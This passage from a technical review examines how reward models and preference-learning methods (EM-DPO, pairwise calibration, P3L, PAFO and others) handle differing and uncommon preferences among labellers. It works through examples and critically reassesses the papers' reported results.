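The total number of labels, N, overstates how much data there is for estimating a direction that matters only to a small group. Suppose the liking for quoted scripture is one of the five directions, and only ten of the 2,500 people care about it. Everyone else has zero weight on that direction, so their labels don't help estimate it. That leaves 10 × 20 = 200 labels to estimate 100 numbers, so the group's error from this direction alone is about 100/200 = 0.5.

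The population average doesn't show the problem. An error of 0.5 for ten people, averaged over all 2,500, is 0.002, which is exactly one direction's share of the overall 0.01. The formula is therefore right on average, even though the ten people's error from this direction is 250 times the direction's average.

Reducing their error to 0.01 would take 10,000 labels from people who care about scripture, for example 20 from each of 500 people. Finding those 500 by random recruitment would mean recruiting 125,000 people. Recruiting the group directly is far cheaper if the developer knows that it exists and where to look. People who dislike quoted scripture would also help if the model allows negative weights. Asking the original ten for 200 labels each would reduce the error to 0.05, but the result would describe those ten and might miss variation among others like them.

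Du and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it requires every direction to carry roughly a 1/K share of everyone's squared weights. That share is 20% here, but the scripture direction carries at most 0.4%.

Some results bound the error for each person instead of the average error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves such a bound for a table of people's scores for items. When there are many more people than items, the number of comparisons needed per person depends on the number of dimensions, two quantities called κ and μ, and logarithmic factors, but not otherwise on the number of items. In work on such tables, κ usually measures how unequal the directions are in strength, and μ measures how concentrated a direction is in a few people or items. A rare preference tends to make both large, so the guarantee is weakest for people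 with rare preferences, who need it most.

### What the theory takes for granted

These theorems assume that a few directions describe people's preferences and don't test whether that is true. Most of the bounds concern excess error, the gap between the fitted model and the best model of the same form. If the best model of that form predicts someone's preferences badly, the fitted model can have zero excess error and still predict them badly.

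Sharing a metric across people can make predictions worse if their preferences don't fully fit it, as Canal and colleagues' data on colour preferences show. Each of 48 people judged every pair of 37 colours, and the researchers varied how many of those judgements they used for training. A single metric for everyone predicted slightly better than separate metrics with fewer than 20 pairs per person, but worse with many more pairs. Colours have only three features, so a separate model soon has enough labels. With thousands of features, it might never have enough, and the error from assuming a common structure would be harder to detect.

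Another assumption is that preferences are linear in the embedding. A weighted sum can describe someone who likes jokes in casual conversation but not in medical advice only if the embedding already represents that combination of joke and context. Du and colleagues also treat nonlinear representations, replacing dK with a measure of the representation's flexibility, which could be very large for a language model trained end to end.

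The bounds also treat labels as independent, given the person who made them, and most require knowing who that person was. In Community Alignment, counting the three pairs from each pick as separate labels triples both N and n, which cuts the calculated error to a third even though people made no additional choices. Labellers can also make the same mistakes. If the instructions lead all labellers to favour long answers, the estimate converges to the wrong value however large N becomes.

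## Can differing preferences be recovered when labels carry no names?

Many preference datasets don't show which labels came from the same person, even by an arbitrary code. This makes some kinds of disagreement impossible to detect, however many people supply labels.

### Two populations that look the same

Suppose people compare three answers, A, B and C. In one population, half the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, everyone chooses at random. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. The developer can't tell whether people have opposing preferences or no preference, even with more labels of this kind.

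Asking each person to pick a favourite from all three answers separates the two cases. Nobody in the divided population picks B, while a third of the random choosers do. Two comparisons with the same labeller code also separate them. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but only half of the random choosers who pick A over B also pick B over C.

Real people are less consistent, but the problem remains. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a score gap of g between two answers picks the first with probability σ(g), where σ is the logistic function. Someone with exactly opposite tastes picks it with probability 1 − σ(g), so the two average to one half whatever g is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that one comparison per person does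 not identify the distribution of preferences, because different distributions can produce exactly the same data. Asking people for their first choice among three answers still helps when there is noise. If one camp scores answers A, B and C as 2, 0 and −2 and the other scores them as −2, 0 and 2, about 12% of people pick B, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Suppose 70% of people have one taste and 30% have the opposite one. The first answer wins with probability 0.7σ(g) + 0.3(1 − σ(g)) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(g). A population in which 40% have the first taste and 60% choose at random gives the same probability on every pair. The data therefore can't show whether 30% of people have the opposite taste or nobody does.

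The proof depends on people having exactly opposite preferences, and a preference that everyone shares can break the symmetry. Suppose everyone likes coherent answers, but half like long answers and half dislike them. When answer A is more coherent by 1 and the lengths are equal, A wins 73% of the time. If A is also much longer, so that half the people add 2 to the gap and half subtract 2, A wins only 61% of the time. The drop suggests a hidden disagreement about length, but people could also be choosing less consistently because long answers are harder to judge. Inferring disagreement from the drop therefore relies on the logistic curve being right.

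### What a choice among three identifies

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and other economists proved in 2012. If each of infinitely many people picks one favourite from three answers, those picks identify the whole distribution of preferences. Nobody has to rank the other two. The theorem assumes that:

- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and choices follow the version of the Bradley–Terry model for several answers
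- the features of the answers vary freely in every direction around zero
- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, average squares and higher powers to determine it.

PRISM may violate the third condition, because what its labellers choose to ask about may be related to their preferences. In Community Alignment, labellers choose from four answers, which is the kind of choice the theorem requires.

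The weighted-sum assumption is needed because, once there are four answers, first choices alone can fail to reveal how people's preferences differ. Suppose half of a population rank the answers A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. Whichever answers are on offer, each is the favourite of the same share of people in both populations. First choices therefore can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Under the weighted-sum assumption, the same few weights govern all of a person's choices, which links their preference between A and B to their preference between C and D.

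Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the data determine how common each set of weights is in the population. It does not show which person has which weights or how many labels an accurate estimate would take.

### Sorting labellers into types

EM-DPO, the training method in the same paper, assumes that every labeller belongs to one of K hidden types. It trains a separate language model for each type by direct preference optimisation. The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing who belongs to which type and updating the models:

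1. Start with K copies of a language model, and assume that the types are equally common.
2. For each labeller and each type, multiply the type's share of the population by the probability that its model gives to each of the labeller's choices. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1 for each labeller. These are the labeller's probabilities of belonging to each type.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all labellers.
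4. Retrain every model on everyone's labels, weighting each label by the probability that its labeller belongs to that model's type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Identical copies would stay identical, so the researchers begin with a rough grouping of the labellers. The result can depend on that grouping.

Suppose two types are equally common, and each of a labeller's choices has a probability of 0.8 under the first type's model and 0.4 under the second's. The labeller has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type after one choice and an 89% chance after three. Step 2 can combine the three choices only if the data show that they came from the same person, so EM-DPO needs labeller codes unless everyone gives just one label. The "unobserved" in the paper's title refers to the types.

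Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on simulated labellers choosing between phrases that each express a personality trait, such as "act wild and crazy". Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite weights and each made up 30% of the population. Type 3 made up the other 40%. Each labeller made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table gives accuracy on new choices.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
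|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types and plentiful data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three help the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but type 3 does worse than with a single model. The paper's claim that this combination performs best on accuracy is therefore not true of every type. Weighted by group size, average accuracy rises from 58.0% with one model to 60.4%, still far below the 74.4% for known types. The comparison also favours EM-DPO because each type's score comes from whichever trained model suits it best, while in practice a system would have to match users to models.

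In a second experiment, 1,500 simulated survey respondents from four countries gave 32 answers each. EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, and for Pakistan from 75.4% to 76.7%. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Indonesia and 0.7 points for Mexico.

#### Combining the models by regret

When a system doesn't know a user's type, it needs one model that is acceptable to everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it by regret, which is how much reward a type loses by not having its own model:

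R_k(π) = (type k's average reward from its own model) − (type k's average reward from π)

The min–max regret objective is to find the model π whose largest regret across all types is as small as possible, with a penalty for drifting from the original language model. The max-min objective is instead to make the lowest reward of any type as high as possible. Suppose type 1 could get a reward of 10 from its own model and type 2 could get 3. One compromise gives them 5 and 3, and another gives them 8 and 2. The first is better under max-min because its lowest reward is 3 rather than 2. The second is better under min–max regret because its largest regret is 2 (10 − 8) rather than 5 (10 − 5).

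Regret suits preference data because it depends only on differences between rewards, as the predicted choices do. Identifying the type with the lowest reward requires more than those differences. Regret still depends on the scale of the rewards, so people who choose more consistently count for more.

To find the compromise, the researchers train one model on everyone's labels, measure each type's regret at intervals, and give more weight to the labels of types with high regret. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14. These regrets are for the groups EM-DPO found, and it found four in the personality data although the simulation had only three types. If the algorithm merges a small group into a larger one, the calculation leaves out the small group's own regret.

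### Matching the split on every pair

A developer who can't recover individual people's preferences might settle for reproducing how the population divides on each pair of responses. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this pairwise calibration in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Their method doesn't need labeller IDs, but it does need several people to judge each pair, and few datasets include that many judgements.

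The method uses an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the combined weight of the models that score an answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A, the models that score A higher should have a combined weight of 0.7. The calibration error, ε, is the squared difference between the combined weight and the share of people, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers.

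The paper proves that for any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, has an error of at most ε. The proof draws k people at random and uses each person's true reward as one model. If a share p of the population prefers A in a given pair, the share among the k people has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an error within that bound. Twenty-five models are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 for 5 points, however large the population is.

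The proof doesn't show how to find these models, because nobody observes people's true rewards. Halpern and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A low average error is weak evidence that rare preferences were recovered. In the earlier example, where four people in a thousand care about quoted scripture, a random draw of 25 people has a 90% chance of including none of them. The researchers also prove that removing the reward models that disagree most with the population worsens calibration by only a limited amount. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it could just as easily remove an uncommon, harmless preference.

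#### Training an ensemble

In practice, Halpern and colleagues train the reward models one at a time. The first learns to predict the share of labellers who preferred each answer, such as 0.7, instead of just the majority's choice. Each later model learns to predict the remaining error, and the program then recalculates every model's weight.

They trained eight models on each of four datasets. Three of the datasets had an average of between 3.5 and 7.6 people judging each pair, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used simulated labellers. On new prompts, ensembles of only two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single model that always votes for one answer could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

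That single model is a weak baseline. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that always votes for A has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can output a probability of 0.7 and have no error on that pair. The experiment shows that a few models' votes can represent a divided population, but it doesn't show that they predict the division better than one ordinary reward model.

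#### Why the ensemble's members may match nobody

In the divided population, an ensemble whose two models rank the answers A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated, but so is one whose models rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. A system built on the second ensemble would offer B to half its users, although B is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of pairs can't determine how many people would rank each answer first in a larger set, and they suggest asking people to rank several answers or choose among them.

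The same ambiguity affects choices on different prompts. Suppose half of people want brief answers to factual questions, and half want a warm tone in personal advice. These may be the same people or entirely different ones, and the split on each prompt would be the same either way. A calibrated ensemble could therefore contain a model for someone who wants both, even if no such person exists. This matters if the system offers each user one of the models as a match for their tastes, but not if it only has to reproduce the split on one pair at a time.

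### What a single model needs to know about its labellers

A developer might want a single model for everyone. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, aim to maximise the average reward across types of people. They justify the average with a theorem about rules that score an answer using only people's rewards for that answer. Adding a constant to one type's rewards changes none of its choices, so it shouldn't change the ranking of answers either. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, so the theorem excludes the max-min objective. It doesn't exclude min-max regret, which also depends on each type's rewards for other answers.

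Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown that anonymous comparisons don't reveal average reward. Ordinary training instead ranks answers by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking in 306 of them. They then asked how much information about labellers would be enough to do better.

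#### Two labels from the same person

Linking labels in pairs already allows an approximate correction. Suppose two equally common types have score gaps of 2.5 and −0.5 between answers A and B, so the average gap is 1. The types choose A with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.38, which average 0.65. Ordinary training interprets 0.65 as a gap of 0.62, well below the true average. The correction uses a more accurate formula for the share of people who choose A:

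P(A) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

Here m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example, V = 2.25 and the formula gives 0.63, which is much closer to 0.65 than σ(1) = 0.73 is. The formula is less accurate when people disagree strongly. With gaps of 4 and −2, the true share is 0.55 but the formula gives 0.32.

Estimating V requires pairs of labels known to come from the same person. If half of people always choose A and half always choose B, someone asked twice would choose A both times with probability 0.5. If everyone chooses at random, that probability is 0.25. Labellers don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on pairs of labels from different questions can estimate it. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only on a small artificial problem with 40 prompts and 40 answers.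 It moved the trained model towards the ideal one, and worked better when they made it stronger than the theory recommends.

#### One label from every type

If a member of every type judges every pair, the types' average score gap can be learned exactly, but the method is wasteful because it keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that everyone chooses A, divided by the probability that everyone chooses B, is e raised to the sum of the types' score gaps. With gaps of 2.5 and −0.5, two types both choose A 34.9% of the time and both choose B 4.7% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or e², so the gaps sum to 2 and the method correctly gives an average of 1.

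The method discards the other 60% of pairs. With ten types, each about equally likely to choose either option, it would discard about 99.8%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method can avoid this waste if it trains the language model directly on such labels and reaches the right answer with unlimited data. To use all the labels, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the data with the average. That requires more training and storage, and both approaches require knowing the types in advance.

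The researchers tested the agreement method on chatbot answers with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of new pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For language models trained directly, unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers created the unanimous labels by redrawing the three types' choices on each pair until they matched, so they didn't have to discard any pairs. Real labelling would lose every pair on which the labellers disagreed.

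### Learning directions from anonymous labels

Another option is to use anonymous labels only for the shared directions, and set the weights from a new user's own answers. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this for simulated robots and cars. They adapted the idea from a method for language models. Their version, P3L, has four steps:

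1. An encoder learns to turn each recording of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers, without using any preference labels.
2. For each comparison, the program subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's.
3. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The program keeps both each direction and its opposite, so that it can represent dislikes.
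4. A new user compares some recordings. Directions that predict this user's choices better get more weight, and reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximise the weighted sum.

The method assumes that preferences are linear in the encoder's numbers, and developers must set the number of directions in advance. They must also know that the answers in step 4 all come from one person, so only the training data are anonymous.

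P3L avoids the identification problem without solving it, because the training labels have little effect on the directions. Reversing a label turns a difference d into −d, but principal component analysis uses the product ddᵀ, which stays the same. The labels matter only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. In a population divided evenly between opposite tastes, that average is zero, so random labels would give the same directions. The directions mostly describe how the recordings differ, and P3L has to learn from the new user's answers which differences matter. The analysis may drop a quality that varies little between recordings, even if people care about it a lot.

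Kalra and colleagues also built a version that uses labeller codes. Its encoder learns to place recordings preferred by the same person close together. The table compares the two versions on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, where each simulated user wants one task done, such as opening the microwave.

| Possible tasks | Choices predicted, with codes | Choices predicted, anonymous | Task success, with codes | Task success, anonymous |
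|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 90.4% | 83.4% | 33.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 4.6% |

The anonymous version predicts choices much better than a pooled reward model, which gets 50% to 55% right, but the robots it trains rarely do what the user wants. With four tasks, they succeed less often than robots trained by variational preference learning, which uses codes and has a 10.3% success rate. Anonymity hurts performance less in a simpler problem, where an arm reaches for one of four goals. There the anonymous version predicts 93.5% of choices correctly, against 93.0% with codes, and its controllers earn an average reward of 28.6, against 31.7 with codes and 16.7 for a pooled reward model.

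## Are people with uncommon preferences predicted as accurately as the rest?

In simulations, preference models usually predict people with uncommon preferences less accurately than everyone else, and personalised models often do too. Some of these gaps exceed 40 percentage points. Studies of real people are fewer and mostly find much smaller gaps.

### Common preferences dominate training

Training usually minimises a loss summed over all labels, so it can favour a change that makes predictions slightly better for many people but much worse for a few. Suppose 5% of labels come from people with an uncommon preference, and a change raises the loss on each of their labels by 0.1 while lowering it by 0.01 on every other label. The total loss falls, because 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 is more than 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. It would rise only if people with the uncommon preference supplied more than about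 9.1% of the labels.

Li and colleagues point out that a pooled model's error for the minority grows as the majority's share grows. Suppose the majority chooses answer A with probability 0.8 and the minority with probability 0.3. With a 60–40 split, the pooled probability is 0.6, which is off by 0.2 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority. With a 95–5 split, it is 0.775, which is off by 0.025 for the majority and 0.475 for the minority.

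Person weights reduce this conflict, but the majority's labels still largely determine the shared directions. Counting every labeller equally, as LoRe does, doesn't help if people in the minority each give as many labels as everyone else.

### Shrinkage pulls unusual people towards the average

A model that shrinks people's weights towards the population average makes its largest errors on those furthest from it. Suppose the weights on one direction have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and each label gives a reading of a person's weight with a noise variance of 4. After n labels, the best estimate is

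n/(n + 4) × (average of the person's own readings) + 4/(n + 4) × 1

For someone with an unusual true weight of −2, the expected estimate is 0 after two labels and −1.5 after 20. For a typical person, whose true weight is 1, the expected estimate is 1 after any number of labels, so when both people have given equally few labels, only the unusual person's estimate is biased.

After two labels, the unusual person's estimate is as likely to be positive as negative. Without shrinkage, it would have the wrong sign only about 8% of the time. But dropping shrinkage would triple the average squared error across the population, from 0.67 to 2. In this example, shrinkage after two labels increases the expected error only for people whose weights are more than 2 from the mean, about 5% of the population.

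Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this kind of shrinkage to 1,394 real people from PRISM. A pooled reward model scored each answer, and a separate line for each person converted that score into a rating from 0 to 100:

rating = slope × reward + offset

A single line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinking the slopes and offsets of those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%, probably compared with the single line, since it beat the unshrunk lines for 77.3%. Raj notes that people with few ratings are pulled hardest towards the average and may come disproportionately from under-represented groups. He recommends a separate audit of minority raters where people with unusual preferences matter to the decision.

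The study is more about how people use a rating scale than about which answers they prefer. A line with a positive slope keeps any two answers in the same order, so shrinkage left accuracy on comparisons at 68.3%. Only one person had a negative slope after shrinkage, meaning answers with higher pooled rewards got lower ratings. Few PRISM participants seem to have wanted the opposite of what the pooled model predicted, although shrinkage itself makes negative slopes rarer.

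### A small model can leave out a preference

More labels from a person reduce the effect of shrinkage, but they can't make up for a direction the model lacks. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of each person's choices, and 5% of people care about only one direction. If the program drops that direction to keep the rank low, and the remaining directions carry no information about these people's choices, accuracy for them falls to 50%. Average accuracy falls only to 78.5% (0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50).

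Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, analyse this problem in recommendation systems, using a table of users' interest in items. A majority of users likes popular items, and a minority likes entirely different, niche ones. The system keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, so if the minority's are the weakest, it loses the minority's preferences but still serves the majority well.

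For example, suppose 90 readers each give ten popular books a score of 1, ten other readers each give ten niche books a score of 1, and all other scores are 0. The singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, are 30 for the popular books and 10 for the niche ones. The best one-direction approximation reproduces every score for the popular books and sets every score for the niche books to 0. A small group's preference can still be kept if it is strong enough. If the niche readers had given their books a score of 4, their singular value would have been 40, and the approximation would have reproduced their scores and set those for the popular books to 0.

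Fedorova and colleagues also trained a small language model to recommend books using data from Goodreads, a website where readers track books. The model mostly recommended popular books to readers who preferred niche ones. The researchers then simulated a campaign in which 80% of the mainstream readers each added one of ten niche books to their records. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved, and overall accuracy changed very little.

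The loss may be less complete in a reward model, which scores the text of an answer, because a missing direction can overlap with the ones the model keeps. For example, if people who want quoted scripture also tend to like formal language, a direction for formality will predict some of their choices.

### Why accuracy can fall below 50%

A model with no information about someone's preferences should correctly predict about half of their choices between two answers. If another model gets only 34% right, reversing its predictions would get 66% right, so it has learned something relevant. The usual explanation is that it predicts the majority's choice, and this person more often chooses the other answer.

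In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) take a majority vote on each comparison and define a minority user as someone who agrees with fewer than half of the results. In PersonalLLM, agreement with the majority ranged from 33% to 93% across eight simulated users. In Reddit TL;DR, it ranged from 81% to 87% across five real labellers, so none of them was a minority user.

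The real labellers may differ more than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the five people with the most labels and counted each person's own vote towards the majority, so even people choosing at random would agree with the majority 69% of the time if all five judged every pair. The definition also covers only extreme cases. Someone may agree with the majority on 70% of comparisons because nearly everyone prefers coherent answers, and still have unusual preferences on the other 30%.

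### The PAFO study

The most direct test of accuracy for people with uncommon preferences comes from Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*. They measure how common a person's preferences are by their support rate. For each of the person's comparisons, they find the share of other users who would make the same choice, and then average these shares:

support(u) = average over u's comparisons of (other users who agree / all other users)

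All the labellers are simulated. The study adapts two datasets:

- PersonalLLM has 100 users, each with a set of weights on ten existing reward models. For each prompt, a user prefers the highest-scoring of eight answers to the lowest-scoring one. The minority consists of the 15 users with the lowest support rates.
- DSP, a dataset of answers in different styles, has 500 users. The preferred style is academic for 60% of users, business for 25%, and entertainment, literary or ordinary for 5% each. A user prefers an answer in their own style to a randomly chosen answer in another. The support rate here is simply the share of users with the same preferred style, and the three 5% groups form the minority.

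In PersonalLLM, the settings put nearly all of a user's weight on a single reward model, so about ten users follow each model. The 15 minority users probably follow one or two reward models that rank responses differently from the others. Each user gives 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing, so minority users have as many labels as everyone else.

The study compares PAFO with a pooled model, three personalised methods (VPL, GPO and P-RLHF) and two modified versions of P-RLHF. One version uses reweighting to give minority labels more influence, and the other uses regularisation to penalise differences between users' reward distributions. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

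| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with regularisation | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
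| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

The low DSP figures are close to what we would expect from a model that had learned only which styles are popular. For a user who likes literary answers, the rejected answer is academic or business half the time, and the model would get all of those comparisons wrong. In the other half, both styles are equally unpopular, so it would get about half of them right, for an overall accuracy of 25%. The pooled model, VPL and GPO all score between 30% and 34%, so VPL and GPO seem to have made little use of information about who was choosing.

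P-RLHF achieves most of PAFO's improvement over the pooled model. It raises minority accuracy by 13.7 points on PersonalLLM and 38.2 on DSP, compared with 18.3 and 43.0 for PAFO. In an earlier comparison, Dong and colleagues similarly judged P-RLHF and separate reward models fair to minority users, but not VPL, GPO or a pooled model. Zhao and colleagues are right that personalisation doesn't guarantee good predictions for the minority, but the choice of personalisation method matters more here than the added fairness training.

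Accuracy still depends partly on support rate under every method. Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each user's accuracy from their support rate. On PersonalLLM, the line's slope was 0.77 for the pooled model, 0.52 for P-RLHF and 0.42 for PAFO. With PAFO, users whose support rate is 10 points higher therefore tend to have accuracy about 4 points higher. The paper's statement that PAFO "breaks the dependency" between accuracy and popularity is too strong.

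#### Specialists and distillation

PAFO trains separate models for the majority and the minority, then combines them by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's labels. It serves as the majority specialist, because common preferences dominate its training.
2. Train a copy of it further on the minority's labels alone. This is the minority specialist.
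3. Copy the minority specialist again and train this last model, called the student, on everyone's labels. For each comparison, the student learns from both the recorded choice and the probability that the labeller's own specialist gives to it.

The student minimises

α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy between the specialist's and the student's probabilities)

where α sets the balance between the recorded choices and the specialists' predictions. The finished student doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to.

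In one DSP example, a user who likes literary answers asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. The preferred answer is a poem, and the rejected one is a numbered list. P-RLHF gives the poem about a 2% chance of being preferred, while PAFO gives it about 66%.

A single model still predicts the minority's choices less accurately than the minority specialist does. Used alone, the specialist predicts 86.67% of the minority's choices on PersonalLLM and 82.73% on DSP, but its accuracy for the majority falls to 74.47% and 49.41%. PAFO achieves only about 29% of the specialist's gain over P-RLHF for the PersonalLLM minority and 37% for the DSP minority.

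A simpler alternative would be to predict each person's choices with the specialist model for their group. Zhao and colleagues reject this because a system often doesn't know a user's group. But every user they tested on PersonalLLM had also supplied training labels, so the researchers knew the groups. Using both specialists would have predicted 86.67% of the minority's choices and 89.29% of the majority's, which is 11.7 points better than PAFO for the minority and 1.8 points worse for the majority. It requires storing two models.

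#### Does any group lose?

Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and none loses. The DSP results don't quite meet this standard compared with the pooled model, because majority accuracy falls from 78.76% to 78.72%. The difference is about four comparisons in 8,500, in effect a tie. DSP's majority accuracy is 0.32 points higher than with P-RLHF, which is also within the range of chance, and 0.26 points lower than with regularisation.

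The majority figure also averages two groups. If accuracy fell by 3 points for people who prefer business answers and rose by 1.25 points for those who prefer academic ones, the average wouldn't change. The minority figure could hide a loss for one of its three styles in the same way. A Pareto improvement requires that no group loses, and these averages can't show that.

PAFO's advantage over reweighting is uncertain on PersonalLLM. The 15 minority users have 300 test comparisons in total. PAFO predicts 225 of them correctly and reweighting predicts 220, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger on DSP, where PAFO gets 26 more of 1,500 minority comparisons right and also does better for the majority.

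The reweighting tested was also mild. The researchers tried multiplying minority labels by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and chose the setting that best preserved majority accuracy while improving fairness. With a minority of 15%, even the largest multiplier raises the minority's share of the total weight only to 18.7%. Weighting the two groups equally would require a multiplier of 5.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show what stronger reweighting would do.

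PAFO's groups would also be difficult to use with real labellers. In a simulation, researchers can calculate what every other user would have chosen on a person's comparisons. In PRISM, nearly every prompt has only one judge, so a developer would have to predict those choices with a model. The predictions would be least reliable for the people the method is meant to help. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do a human audit.

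### How large is the gap among real people?

Research on offensive language addressed this problem before research on reward models did. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) studied how well a model predicts the ratings of members of the group that a text targets. These people are often scarce among annotators. Five annotators rated each text from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each annotator rated about 20 texts.

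A baseline with no information about the annotators was off by an average of 0.88 points for all annotators and 0.89 for members of the targeted group. Adding annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey reduced the errors to 0.69 and 0.73. Predictions improved slightly less for the targeted group, but its error was close to the overall error in both cases.

The gap was larger for average ratings. The baseline's error in predicting a text's average rating was 0.49 for all the text's annotators and 0.76 for those in the targeted group. Part of this difference is probably noise, because fewer people contribute to the group's average. When members of the targeted group found a text at least somewhat offensive, the baseline's error was 0.96 and the best model's was 0.80.

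Gârbacea cites this study as evidence that models systematically mispredict minority annotators even when they capture majority preferences well. The individual ratings only weakly support that claim. Errors also did not simply follow group size. The model's predictions were among its most accurate for nonbinary and Native American annotators and among its least accurate for liberals, political independents and transgender people.

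A newer result from PRISM also suggests a small gap. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its method, which groups people into learned prototypes, was 65.32% accurate when every comparison counted equally and 65.21% when every prototype did. The prototypes ranged from 18 to 930 comparisons, so the method did about as well on small prototypes as on large ones. However, the method forms the prototypes itself, so this calculation won't reveal whether it has placed someone with an unusual preference in a large prototype with people unlike them.

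### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Some studies compare models with demographic groups instead of measuring how common each person's preferences are. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on 493 opinion questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans. Each model scored every possible answer. Elle then converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

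Some models matched people more closely than others overall, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them tended to give a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

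These results differ from earlier findings about language models, which, according to Gârbacea, match the opinions of liberal, educated and Western people more closely. Elle's method may explain part of the difference. If a reward model gives similar scores to every answer, the resulting probabilities are nearly even, which best matches groups whose members disagree. A religious or political group with strong shared convictions would then match poorly, whichever answers the model favored.

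Elle also tried adding a description of the target group to the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched the groups better without the description. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Models for content moderation show a similar pattern. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared their labels with those of real annotators in ten groups defined by age, gender and region. On three of the four datasets, the models' labels were least like those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On the fourth, the closest groups varied by model.

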